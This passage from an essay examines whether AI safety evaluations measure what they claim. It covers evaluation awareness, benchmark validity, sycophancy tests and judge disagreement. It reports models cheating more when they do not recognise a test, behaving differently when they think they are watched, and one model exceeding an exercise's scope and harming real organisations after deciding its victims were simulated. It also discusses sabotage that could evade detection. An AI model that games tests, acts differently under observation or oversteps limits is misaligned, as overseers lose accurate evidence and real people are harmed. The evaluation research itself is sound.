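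In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), another writer on the forum LessWrong, tried to measure the effect on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same statement barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The comparison used only one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But if real use resembles the runs without the statement, a tester who saw only the runs with it would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five, an example of what Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness.

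OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models it studied did worse in safety tests than on comparable decisions in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and a correct description moved its success rate in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The gap was also largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose, which suggests that their low scores partly reflect construct-irrelevant difficulty.

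The two results may be compatible, because the line peralice added to the prompt mentioned what the benchmark measured and so came close to stating a purpose.

Findings on how test awareness affects a model's behaviour are hard to reconcile. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert misbehaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it. Yet *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' saying they are in a test has little effect on what they do. Perhaps what a model says about a test affects its behaviour differently from what it registers internally. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify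 which kind of awareness was measured.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said so often that it was in a test. This was reasonable because the evaluator could not be sure of even the direction of the resulting bias, and so could not correct for it.

A model's belief that nothing was real is a weak excuse for a bad result, as an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

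Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently concluded, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. The report recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This must be right, because a model that too readily concludes that its victims are imaginary is dangerous even if it would treat people well when it believed they were real.

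Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause is better training or better recognition of tests. Either would produce good scores, so repeating the same test could not show which explanation is correct.

For common behaviours, this obstacle is practical, because testers can compare scores with records of real use. Researchers who can alter a model's internals have another option. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. But they knew what success would look like because they had created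 the difference themselves, whereas nobody knows an ordinary model's true behaviour in advance.

Records of real use are also limited by how well people can see what agents are doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. For a rare, catastrophic behaviour, a record from real use would come only after the harm was done.

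### What a model says and what it does as an agent

In the institute's simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It would therefore have given the right answer on a questionnaire.

Many safety tests are questionnaires that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model to judge or choose an action. One question in TrustLLM, a widely cited example, casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something lethal or keep the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such answers lack construct validity as evidence about agents. Using them as evidence requires assuming that a model's answers predict its behaviour inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, memory and a stream of information.

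They illustrate the difference with a model due for replacement. In the questionnaire, the model reads that it will be retired tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would. The agent instead receives a fire safety policy, a folder of files, colleagues' messages about lunch and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. Nobody points out that there is a decision to make. The agent can also take many small steps, see what happens after each and revise its plan, whereas the questionnaire ends after one answer.

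A model's answers about a described situation might match its behaviour in the real one for either of two reasons. The description might put the model in the same internal state as the real situation, though this is hard to believe when small changes in wording can change the answers. Or the model might predict its own behaviour, which requires it to know how it would act and to report this truthfully. There is some evidence of such self-knowledge. After extra training on its own answers, a model predicts them better than another model given the same training, and models trained to write insecure code can report that tendency. But these are simple tasks, such as predicting the second character of an answer, and they are much easier than predicting one's conduct over hours of work in an unfamiliar office.

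The argument is convincing against reading the rate of bad answers on a questionnaire as the rate of bad actions, but less convincing against using those answers to predict conduct. Its best evidence comes from experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues, cited by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, in which models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. Some of the other evidence is weaker. For instance, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mention that a model with access to tools reached 27.3 percent accuracy on one dataset, compared with 3.9 percent for a similar model without tools. This shows that agents can do more, but it doesn't show whether a model's answers about right and wrong predict its conduct.

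A questionnaire might still rank models correctly. Suppose three models give harmful answers 1, 5 and 10 percent of the time and, as agents, take harmful actions 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time. The questionnaire would greatly underestimate how often each model acts harmfully, but it would put the three in the right order. To find out whether real questionnaires rank models correctly, researchers would have to give many models both kinds of test and compare the rankings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open.

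One of their cases suggests that rankings can fail too. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard training with human feedback to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. A questionnaire would have ranked the retrained model well above the original, although much of the misalignment remained. So the ranking seems least trustworthy when developers compare a model before and after safety training, a comparison they often want to make.

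People's answers to hypothetical questions can also differ from their behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite one study in which answers to trolley-style dilemmas failed to predict what people did when they faced a real one. In another study they cite, people's answers matched their behaviour less closely when the question gave less context, which suggests that more detailed descriptions would help somewhat.

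This obstacle is mostly practical, since testers can put agents in realistic situations and watch them. They can also check whether such a test detects a known bad tendency by running it on *model organisms*, models that researchers have trained to have that tendency. These methods take more work than a questionnaire, and they don't solve everything, because customers build scaffolds that the developer has never seen, and an agent may recognise even a realistic test.

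### Whether the trait is a quantity at all

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychologists mostly assumed that traits such as intelligence and anxiety are quantities, when they should have tested this before claiming to measure them. Length is a quantity because lengths have an order and also add up. The length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their individual lengths, so it makes sense to say that one rod is twice as long as another. Whether intelligence or anxiety has this kind of structure is an empirical question. The psychologist S. S. Stevens made it easy to skip that question in 1946 by defining measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, which almost any scoring scheme does.

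Counts and rates are quantities, so Michell's objection does not apply to them. It arises when someone treats a rate, such as the percentage of shutdown requests a model accepts, as an amount of corrigibility. An increase from 50 to 60 percent is the same change in the rate as an increase from 89 to 99 percent, but nobody has shown that it is the same change in corrigibility.

If a trait such as honesty had an order but no scale, researchers could still say that model A is more honest than model B, find the median answer, or require a new model to be at least as honest as a reference model, but they could not say that A is twice as honest as B or that honesty improved more this year than last year.

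Averages would also be unjustified if graders could establish only the order of the grades. Suppose they sort answers into five levels of honesty, from an outright lie at level 1 to volunteering an unwelcome truth at level 5. Model A gives three answers at level 2. Model B gives two at level 1 and one at level 5. If the levels count as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, B has the higher average, 2.33 against 2. But if only the order is known, graders could just as well use 1, 3, 3.5, 4 and 5, and then A has the higher average, 3 against 2.33. The median answer favours A either way. A published average of honesty grades may therefore depend on a choice of numbers that nobody has defended.

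Burden makes a similar point about test percentages in general. A system that scores 80 percent is probably better than one that scores 50 percent on the same test, but we can't tell from the scores how good either is, because the questions may all have been easy.

Michell's standard may be too demanding. People measured temperature usefully before they had a theory of it. Alexandrova and Haybron discuss a related tradition, the representational theory of measurement, which requires showing that the structure of observable relations matches that of the numbers. They think a measure that fits the background knowledge about a trait should be enough, and leave open whether psychology needs anything more.

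Still, the assumption that resistance is a quantity can be partly tested. Testers could vary two features of a shutdown scenario, the operator's seniority and the value of the unfinished work, and record only which combinations produce more resistance. If both features add to or subtract from a single quantity, seniority should reduce resistance whatever the work is worth. If the model resists a senior operator less than a junior one when the work is trivial, but more when it is valuable, no additive scale will fit. Passing this test would not prove that resistance is a quantity, and stricter tests exist.

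If a trait fails such checks, no better test will turn it into a quantity. At present, the obstacle is mostly that people haven't run the checks. A failure would also matter less for a release decision than for a chart of progress, because a threshold only requires that models can be ranked. A trait with several parts may not allow even a ranking. If model A accepts shutdown more readily than model B but resists retraining more, neither is more corrigible overall until someone decides how much each part matters, which is again a question of values.

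### How often resistance is temporary

People have often called a trait unmeasurable shortly before someone measured it. Evaluation awareness is a good example. In 2024 the evidence was an anecdote from a retrieval test, in which Claude 3 Opus speculated that a sentence had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". In a broader set of tests that same year, models had to tell whether short excerpts came from evaluation or deployment. Needham and colleagues published a dedicated benchmark in 2025.

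By September 2026, Li and colleagues could correct faults in the benchmark. Needham's team had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them for every model, which understated the ability of some models by up to 0.08 AUROC. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model. They also found that every model they asked was less likely to classify a conversation as a test if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores. It should have explained none, so this is construct-irrelevant variance. Few measures in psychology have been examined this closely within two years.

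Testers are also making progress on representative scenarios. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method like Sheahan and Carroll's that starts from anonymised conversations with a recent model, to avoid narrow coverage, unrepresentative prompts and tests that models recognise. OpenAI says the method has revealed blind spots in its other tests and informed decisions about deployment. But the method may not hide the test completely. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations, the original model's style still had an influence.

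These successes came where measurement is easiest. Li and colleagues measured a capability and left aside whether models tend to think about tests and act on the thought, which they call a nascent measurement problem. They also knew where each transcript came from, so they could mark every answer right or wrong. Lying about tool use can be checked in a similar way, because a log shows whether the model ran the search it claims to have run. It is reasonable to expect a usable test within a few years for traits that leave this kind of record, but no log shows whether a model would resist its overseers in a situation that has never occurred.

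## What is dropped when a trait is turned into a test

Before testing a model for a trait such as sycophancy, researchers must decide what the word covers, then how to look for it and what to count. They can leave out part of the trait at each step. If they tend to leave out the parts that are hardest to measure, the omissions are systematic.

### Four levels between a word and a number

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels, adapted from a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The *background concept* is the full range of meanings people give a word. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, including which observable behaviour counts. The *instrument* is the procedure for scoring that behaviour, such as instructions for graders and a rule for adding up their grades. The *measurement* is the result of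 applying the instrument to a particular set of outputs.

Suppose a team wants to know how much of a model's text demeans social groups. The background concept includes every group and every way of demeaning it. The team picks women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and defines demeaning text by a list of patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. These choices leave out all other groups and any patterns the team didn't think of, such as calling people with disabilities "inspirational". When the team implements the test, a bug in the scoring code may also leave one of the listed patterns out of the total.

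In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues call such failures "slippage" between levels. They add that a team has to define the population it wants to describe. If the outputs come from testers who were trying to provoke the model, the score will greatly overstate how often ordinary users see demeaning text.

Some loss is unavoidable when defining a trait, because people use the same word for different purposes. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, give the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer may care about accuracy in one application, while a cognitive scientist wants to compare the model with human thinking. A definition that suits one leaves out what the other cares about.

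Wallach and colleagues object that machine learning researchers often skip the second level, an explicit definition, and go straight from a loose idea to an instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relied on crowdworkers who were given no precise definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts. If there is no explicit definition to compare a test with, nobody can work out what the test has left out.

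### How sycophancy became giving in

Dictionaries define sycophancy roughly as insincere praise of powerful people to gain an advantage. Most AI research dropped the motive from the start. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers now treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs, since they usually cannot observe intent. This is sensible, but it means that a model that abandons a correct answer because it was never sure of it looks the same as one that does so to please the user.

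Researchers can drop insincerity later, for statistical reasons. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 statements about nine facets of sycophancy, including inauthenticity, and had 877 people rate chatbot conversations over three studies. They removed the statements about sincerity and naturalness because these made the estimates unstable and related inconsistently to the others. The eight statements in the final scale cover uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Perhaps readers of a transcript can't judge whether a chatbot is sincere. If so, the scale is better without those statements, but it measures something narrower than the dictionary definition of sycophancy.

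The scale also nearly lost its items about disagreement. In the first study, the chatbots disagreed with users so rarely that the ratings were too lopsided to analyse. Rehani and colleagues brought the items back because they thought disagreement was theoretically important, and used new conversations in which some chatbots did disagree. "Disagreed with A's points", scored in reverse, became one of the strongest items on the scale. Selecting items by statistics alone would have removed one of the best signs of sycophancy because nearly every chatbot showed it.

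The early tests of sycophancy were even narrower. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues counted how often a model repeated the answer that a user seemed to prefer, and Sharma and colleagues then tested whether models matched users' views, gave way on facts or copied users' mistakes. In a typical test, researchers ask a factual question, reply "Are you sure?" when the model answers correctly, and count how often it changes its answer. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that this doesn't distinguish sycophancy from a general lack of robustness. They also found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the behaviour as sycophantic.

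A test that only counts changed answers gives a perfect score to a model that never changes its answer, even when the user is right. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* addresses this by also measuring "correction selectivity", whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones.

All these tests need an answer key. They work when a user says "I think Nice is the capital of France", but not when a user asks how to approach a difficult coworker. The second user hasn't stated a fact that anyone can check, yet a model that accepts without question that the coworker is the problem has taken the user's side. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) noted in *Social Sycophancy* that such requests for advice and support are among the most common uses of chatbots. The tests' definition of sycophancy had therefore left out much of what people meant by the word, in the situations where they were most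 likely to encounter it.

### What a broader test found

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the published version of that work, defines sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's *face*, a sociological term for the self-image a person wants to maintain. The benchmark measures four behaviours: validating the user's feelings, giving vague suggestions when clear guidance is needed, accepting the user's framing, and siding with whichever party to a moral conflict is telling the story.

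For each of the first three, GPT-4o reads a response and marks the behaviour as present (1) or absent (0). The score is the model's average minus the average for human responses to the same prompts:

*S* = mean(*s*_model − *s*_human)

A score of zero means the model affirms people as often as other people do. On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models validated the user's feelings in 72 percent of their responses on average, compared with 22 percent for humans, which gives a score of 0.50. They avoided clear guidance in 84 percent (humans 21 percent) and accepted the user's framing in 88 percent (humans 60 percent). Another 2,000 posts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and readers had agreed that the poster was at fault. On these posts, the models preserved face 46 percentage points more often than humans did.

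The fourth behaviour needs a different method, because a model that excuses a poster may simply have different moral standards from Reddit's. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which the poster was not at fault, had GPT-4o retell each from the wrongdoer's side, and made the models label the narrator of each version "at fault" or "not at fault". In 48 percent of pairs, the models judged both narrators not at fault, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent moral view.

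Older tests would have missed most of this, and they can't replace the new one. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which counts how often models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it had made changes to reduce sycophancy. But given 3,777 statements containing doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", GPT-5 left the assumption unchallenged about 95 percent of the time, more often than any other model tested. OpenAI's claim is consistent with this result if the company reduced a different kind of sycophancy.

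The behaviour that early tests of sycophancy left out does harm of its own. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments with 2,405 people, that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility in a conflict.

### Why the repair is only partial

The 2025 version of ELEPHANT included a fifth behaviour, "indirect action", that the published benchmark leaves out. It meant suggesting ways to cope when the user needed to change their situation, such as advising someone to take deep breaths instead of leaving a toxic relationship. Models did this in 53 percent of responses and humans in 17 percent. The judge model's labels for this behaviour had passed the same check against human annotators as its other labels. Cheng and colleagues say that their four behaviours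 are a starting point and not a complete list.

The score also depends on the choice of baseline. Cheng and colleagues had no human responses to compare with for the doubtful assumptions, so they assumed a baseline of 50 percent. The models accepted 86 percent of the assumptions, which gives a score of 0.36. Someone who thinks a model should challenge all of them would use a baseline of zero and report 0.86 from the same data. Cheng and colleagues leave that choice to the reader.

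The retold stories introduce errors into the test itself. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week student project by Wang, checked the retellings and found that 52 percent had lost important details. If a retelling leaves out what the narrator did wrong, "not at fault" may be the right answer. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of moral sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. The test also forces a choice between two labels, so a model cannot answer that both people behaved reasonably.

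Even a perfect test would give different results depending on how the model is accessed. Cheng and colleagues reached the commercial models mainly through programming interfaces, whereas most people use a chat window. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) put posts from ELEPHANT to the same models both ways and found a difference. A developer who tests only through the programming interface is therefore not measuring the behavior that most users encounter.

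Some distinctions may be impossible to detect from a model's text alone. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text told the modes apart with 57.8 percent accuracy, while the model's internal states separated them perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. Part of that separation might come from differences between the situations. But if the modes are real, a developer could remove one, see the overall score improve and not know that the others remained.

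### Which kinds of sycophancy researchers study

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and sorted them by whether the model defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, tone and omission. The table shows how many papers cover each kind, and a paper can count toward more than one.

| | Checkable claims | Opinions and values | User's traits | User's emotions |
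|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| **Implicit** | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Open agreement with a false claim is the most studied kind of sycophancy and the easiest to score. Only one paper covers implicit flattery of a user's abilities, such as judging their work by a lower standard without saying so.

Researchers may also have neglected softened feedback and a deferential tone because they doubted that these count as sycophancy. When Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, 94 percent agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem, but they were divided on whether it includes those two behaviours. Such doubts can't explain the first column, however. The experts broadly accepted that a model is sycophantic when it subtly defers to someone's position, yet four times as many papers study the explicit form. Difficulty of measurement is a better explanation there, and later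 researchers may have widened the gap by copying the first influential tests.

The table probably understates the gap. Ye and colleagues built their categories from the papers they reviewed, so a kind of sycophancy that nobody has studied would have no cell in it.

### Coverage across the field

Sycophancy is one trait, and researchers noticed the gap in its tests within a few years. To see whether other tests have similar gaps, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They classified each by whether people are aware of the risk it tests and whether they understand it:

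- 170 test predefined, known risks, for example by trying a fixed list of prompts that are meant to get around a model's safeguards.
- 33 search for new instances of risks that people already anticipate.
- 5 test well-documented problems from other areas of machine learning that safety testers tend to overlook, such as worse performance on unfamiliar data.
- 2 look for failures that nobody has foreseen.

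Yu and colleagues call these counts indicative because they classified the benchmarks by hand. The imbalance also arises partly because a benchmark needs fixed tasks and a scoring rule, which are hard to write for a failure that nobody has imagined. People who discover a new kind of failure usually describe it first and build a benchmark later. Having only 2 benchmarks in the last group is weak evidence that the field neglects unexpected failures, because much of the search for them happens outside benchmarks.

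A more revealing finding is that 143 of the benchmarks, or 68 percent, use only single-turn exchanges. Longer conversations can be tested, but they cost more and are harder to score. A single-turn test can't detect a model that gives a correct assessment and then softens it a little with each complaint until nothing is left of the assessment. Researchers can measure this, as SYCON Bench does by recording how quickly a model changes position under sustained pressure.

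Scoring also drops the severity of failures. In 79 percent of the 210 benchmarks, the main result is a proportion of passes and failures, and only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. Two models that each fail 2 percent of the time get the same score, even if one fails by making tasteless jokes and the other by encouraging suicide. Yu and colleagues say that the predefined prompts most benchmarks rely on are "optimized for ease of measurement".

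*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a larger set of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 8.1 percent of them were about alignment, so the results mostly describe tests of capability. Definitions of what was being measured were given for 78.2 percent of the benchmarks, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. The paper gives harmlessness as an example. Only about 41 percent of the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition.

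Convenience affected the choice of tasks. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3 percent took all their questions from readily accessible data. Relying on such data can drop content without anyone noticing. If a benchmark reuses questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to work with, and the score won't predict how a model handles larger ones.

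Of the papers reviewed, 53.4 percent offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark without evidence of construct validity may still be valid, but a release committee has no way to tell. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

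### Choosing behaviours that a conversation can reveal

These reviews show a pattern but not the test designers' reasoning. Petrova and Burden (2026) are unusually open about theirs in *Pressure Reveals Character*. Their benchmark has 904 scenarios for 37 behaviours, in categories that include honesty, corrigibility and scheming. It pressures models over several turns, with simulated tools. They write that they prioritised behaviours "both measurable through conversational scenarios and consequential for user safety".

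This statement from one team is direct evidence that measurability influences which behaviours get into a test. Even a very important behaviour can be left out because it doesn't show up in conversation. One example isn't enough to show how common the practice is, but teams that rely on single-turn prompts are probably at least as selective.

A benchmark can also include a behaviour but test only the part that can be measured. The benchmark's scheming category includes resistance to long-horizon sabotage. An agent that sabotages a project over several months could spread the damage across hundreds of small changes that each look like an ordinary mistake. A conversation can show whether a model would propose or agree to such a plan, but not whether it would carry one out unnoticed, which is much of what makes the behaviour dangerous.

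Some selection of this kind is unavoidable and sensible. If graders judge a behaviour little better than chance, including it makes the total score less informative. But some behaviours that are hard to measure in a conversation can be measured in other ways. For example, testers can look for slow sabotage by giving an agent a long project and reviewing the code it leaves behind, though this takes more work.

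Teams can also avoid losing track of what they left out. Wallach and colleagues want teams to settle the definition before they design the instrument, partly so that users and other outsiders can argue for including something before the discussion becomes technical. They concede that teams often have to go back and revise the definition because of feasibility and cost. Chouldechova and colleagues admit that their version of the framework doesn't help anyone decide what to measure. A team could go through all four levels carefully and still narrow the trait to fit the test, but it could publish a list of what it removed and why. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they cover.

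### What automated auditing adds

Tests stay narrow partly because writing long, varied scenarios by hand is slow. Two tools, Bloom and Petri, use language models to do much of this work. Bloom analyses a description of a behaviour and generates a range of scenarios in which the behaviour could appear. Petri is more exploratory and has a model improvise adversarial conversations with the model under test, looking for anything concerning. Petrova and Burden used both tools and added their own scenarios based on real incidents.

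These tools make multi-turn tests much easier to run, which removes one of the main excuses for using single-turn tests. Petri can also adapt to what the tested model does, so it can find failures that nobody wrote a scenario for. It moves testing from the group of 170 in Yu and colleagues' review towards the group of 33.

Bloom's scenarios miss whatever the description leaves out. Given a definition of sycophancy as abandoning correct answers, Bloom could generate thousands of scenarios about facts without including the user with the difficult coworker. Petri depends less on a definition, but people still decide which of its discoveries to keep. Petrova and Burden reviewed every machine-generated scenario for realism, difficulty and fit with the definition of the target behaviour. Checking for fit keeps the benchmark coherent, but it would exclude a scenario that revealed a new problem outside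 the 37 behaviours, unless someone added a category for it.

Automated tests also depend on a judge model. Petrova and Burden checked Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge on 50 scenarios and found that its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score. Agreement on which specific failures had occurred was much worse, at 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though that figure is rough because the sample contained only eight clear failures. Still, a judge that agrees with people about how bad a response is, but not about what is wrong with it, is more useful for ranking models than for finding which behaviours a test has missed.

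## Whether alignment scores behave as the traits should

Developers can discover that an honesty test is flawed without knowing how honest any model is. If two honesty tests rank the same models very differently, either at least one measures something else or the two define honesty differently. If an honesty test ranks models in the same order as a mathematics test, it probably measures ability. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this reasoning into a formal procedure in 1959, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI.

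### The multitrait-multimethod test

The procedure needs at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. Suppose a developer measures honesty and corrigibility in 30 models, first with questionnaires and then by watching the models work as agents. The table below shows invented correlations between the four sets of scores. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how closely a test's scores match when the developer repeats it.

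| | Honesty, questionnaire | Corrigibility, questionnaire | Honesty, agent | Corrigibility, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honesty, questionnaire** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Corrigibility, questionnaire** | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| **Honesty, agent** | 0.45 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| **Corrigibility, agent** | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | (0.80) |

*Convergent* evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, here 0.45 for honesty and 0.40 for corrigibility. *Discriminant* evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different traits. In the invented scores, the convergent correlations exceed the 0.25 and 0.20 between different traits measured by different methods, which is the easier requirement to meet. They should also exceed the correlations between tests that use the same method but are meant to measure different traits, and they don't. Those correlations are 0.70 for the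 two questionnaires and 0.50 for the two agent tests. A model's answers about honesty therefore predict its answers about corrigibility better than they predict its honesty as an agent. High reliability doesn't show that a questionnaire measures the intended trait, because it could be consistently measuring skill at answering questionnaires.

Scores for two traits may correlate because the traits themselves are linked. For example, honest models may be more corrigible. But a real link should appear whichever methods the developer uses, so it cannot explain why the correlation falls from 0.70 to 0.25 or less when the methods differ.

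### Five benchmarks taken apart

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) applied the procedure to five benchmarks that test whether models help with harmful requests: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, so they ought to agree if any benchmarks do.

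Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is a judge model together with its instructions, scale and threshold. Khan and Hadfield-Menell gave every prompt to 13 open models and had all five scorers grade the same responses, which made 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Four of the models were ordinary chat models, three were versions altered to stop refusing requests, and six were versions trained further, for example for finance or medicine.

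The choice of scorer could greatly change the result. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer counts almost any answer to its prompts as unsafe, so it rated 97 percent of responses unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer, which checks for specific harmful details, rated about 12 percent of the same responses unsafe.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the effects of a benchmark's prompts and its scorer by changing each while holding the other fixed. Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099 for changing the prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05), a result they call suggestive. The safest and least safe models kept fairly stable ranks, but one finance model's rank varied by nine places. A developer comparing two mid-ranked models could therefore find either one safer, depending on the benchmark.

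They then treated the categories of harm as traits and the benchmarks as methods. The table gives average correlations between rankings of the models.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
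| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Agreement within a category was higher than agreement across categories in only four of the ten, and in three of those four by less than 0.01. Counting passes is not very informative, because the next three categories fail by less than 0.03. The first column shows a more interesting difference, which is that benchmarks rank the models similarly for the six categories from fraud to malware but hardly agree for the last three.

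### Which way the error leans

Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that benchmarks agree about harms that one can describe concretely. Every scorer judges instructions for committing fraud in much the same way. Whether a model has violated someone's privacy depends more on who is asking and how they will use the answer. When a prompt asked how data breaches expose private information, some scorers penalised any substantial explanation, while others looked for steps a person could follow.

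If this is right, the errors are systematic, and scores are least trustworthy for behaviours that are wrong only in some contexts. A developer who wants a stable score therefore has a reason to test for fraud rather than for privacy violations, which depend more on context.

The support for this conclusion is limited because it comes from only thirteen models. At that sample size, a single rank correlation of 0.84 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.95, and one of 0.29 has an interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.7. Averaging over several pairs of benchmarks reduces this uncertainty less than it would if each pair used different models. The differences of 0.03 or less in the table are therefore noise. The drop from about 0.8 to about 0.35 is large enough to take seriously, especially as it appears in three categories, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the analysis exploratory.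 They also matched categories by their labels. If two benchmarks use different definitions of "privacy", a shared definition might restore much of the agreement.

Some independent evidence supports the direction. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judge models grade responses in English and the same responses translated into five other languages. A consistent judge should reach the same verdict in every language. They measured each judge's agreement across languages on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On whether a response was safe, the judges scored between 0.37 and 0.80 for requests about violence, crime and similar topics. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, and for automated decisions about people, five of the judges scored between 0.09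 and 0.58, and each scored lower than it had on violence. The sixth gave every response of this kind the same verdict, so its agreement could not be calculated.

Part of this difference may be trivial, because the responses about violence were mostly refusals, which are easy to recognise in any language. Violence is also among the easy categories here but among the hard ones in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's table, where it shares a row with hate and harassment. So the topic probably matters less than whether a grader can point to the tested feature in the text.

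A much larger comparison confirms that weak agreement is common. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often correlated weakly, and in some cases a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. Desai and colleagues point out that two benchmarks may disagree because one is invalid or because they define the concept in different but defensible ways. Their concepts, such as bias and refusal, do not match the ten categories of harm, so the study does not establish the direction of the error.

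### When an honesty score measures knowledge

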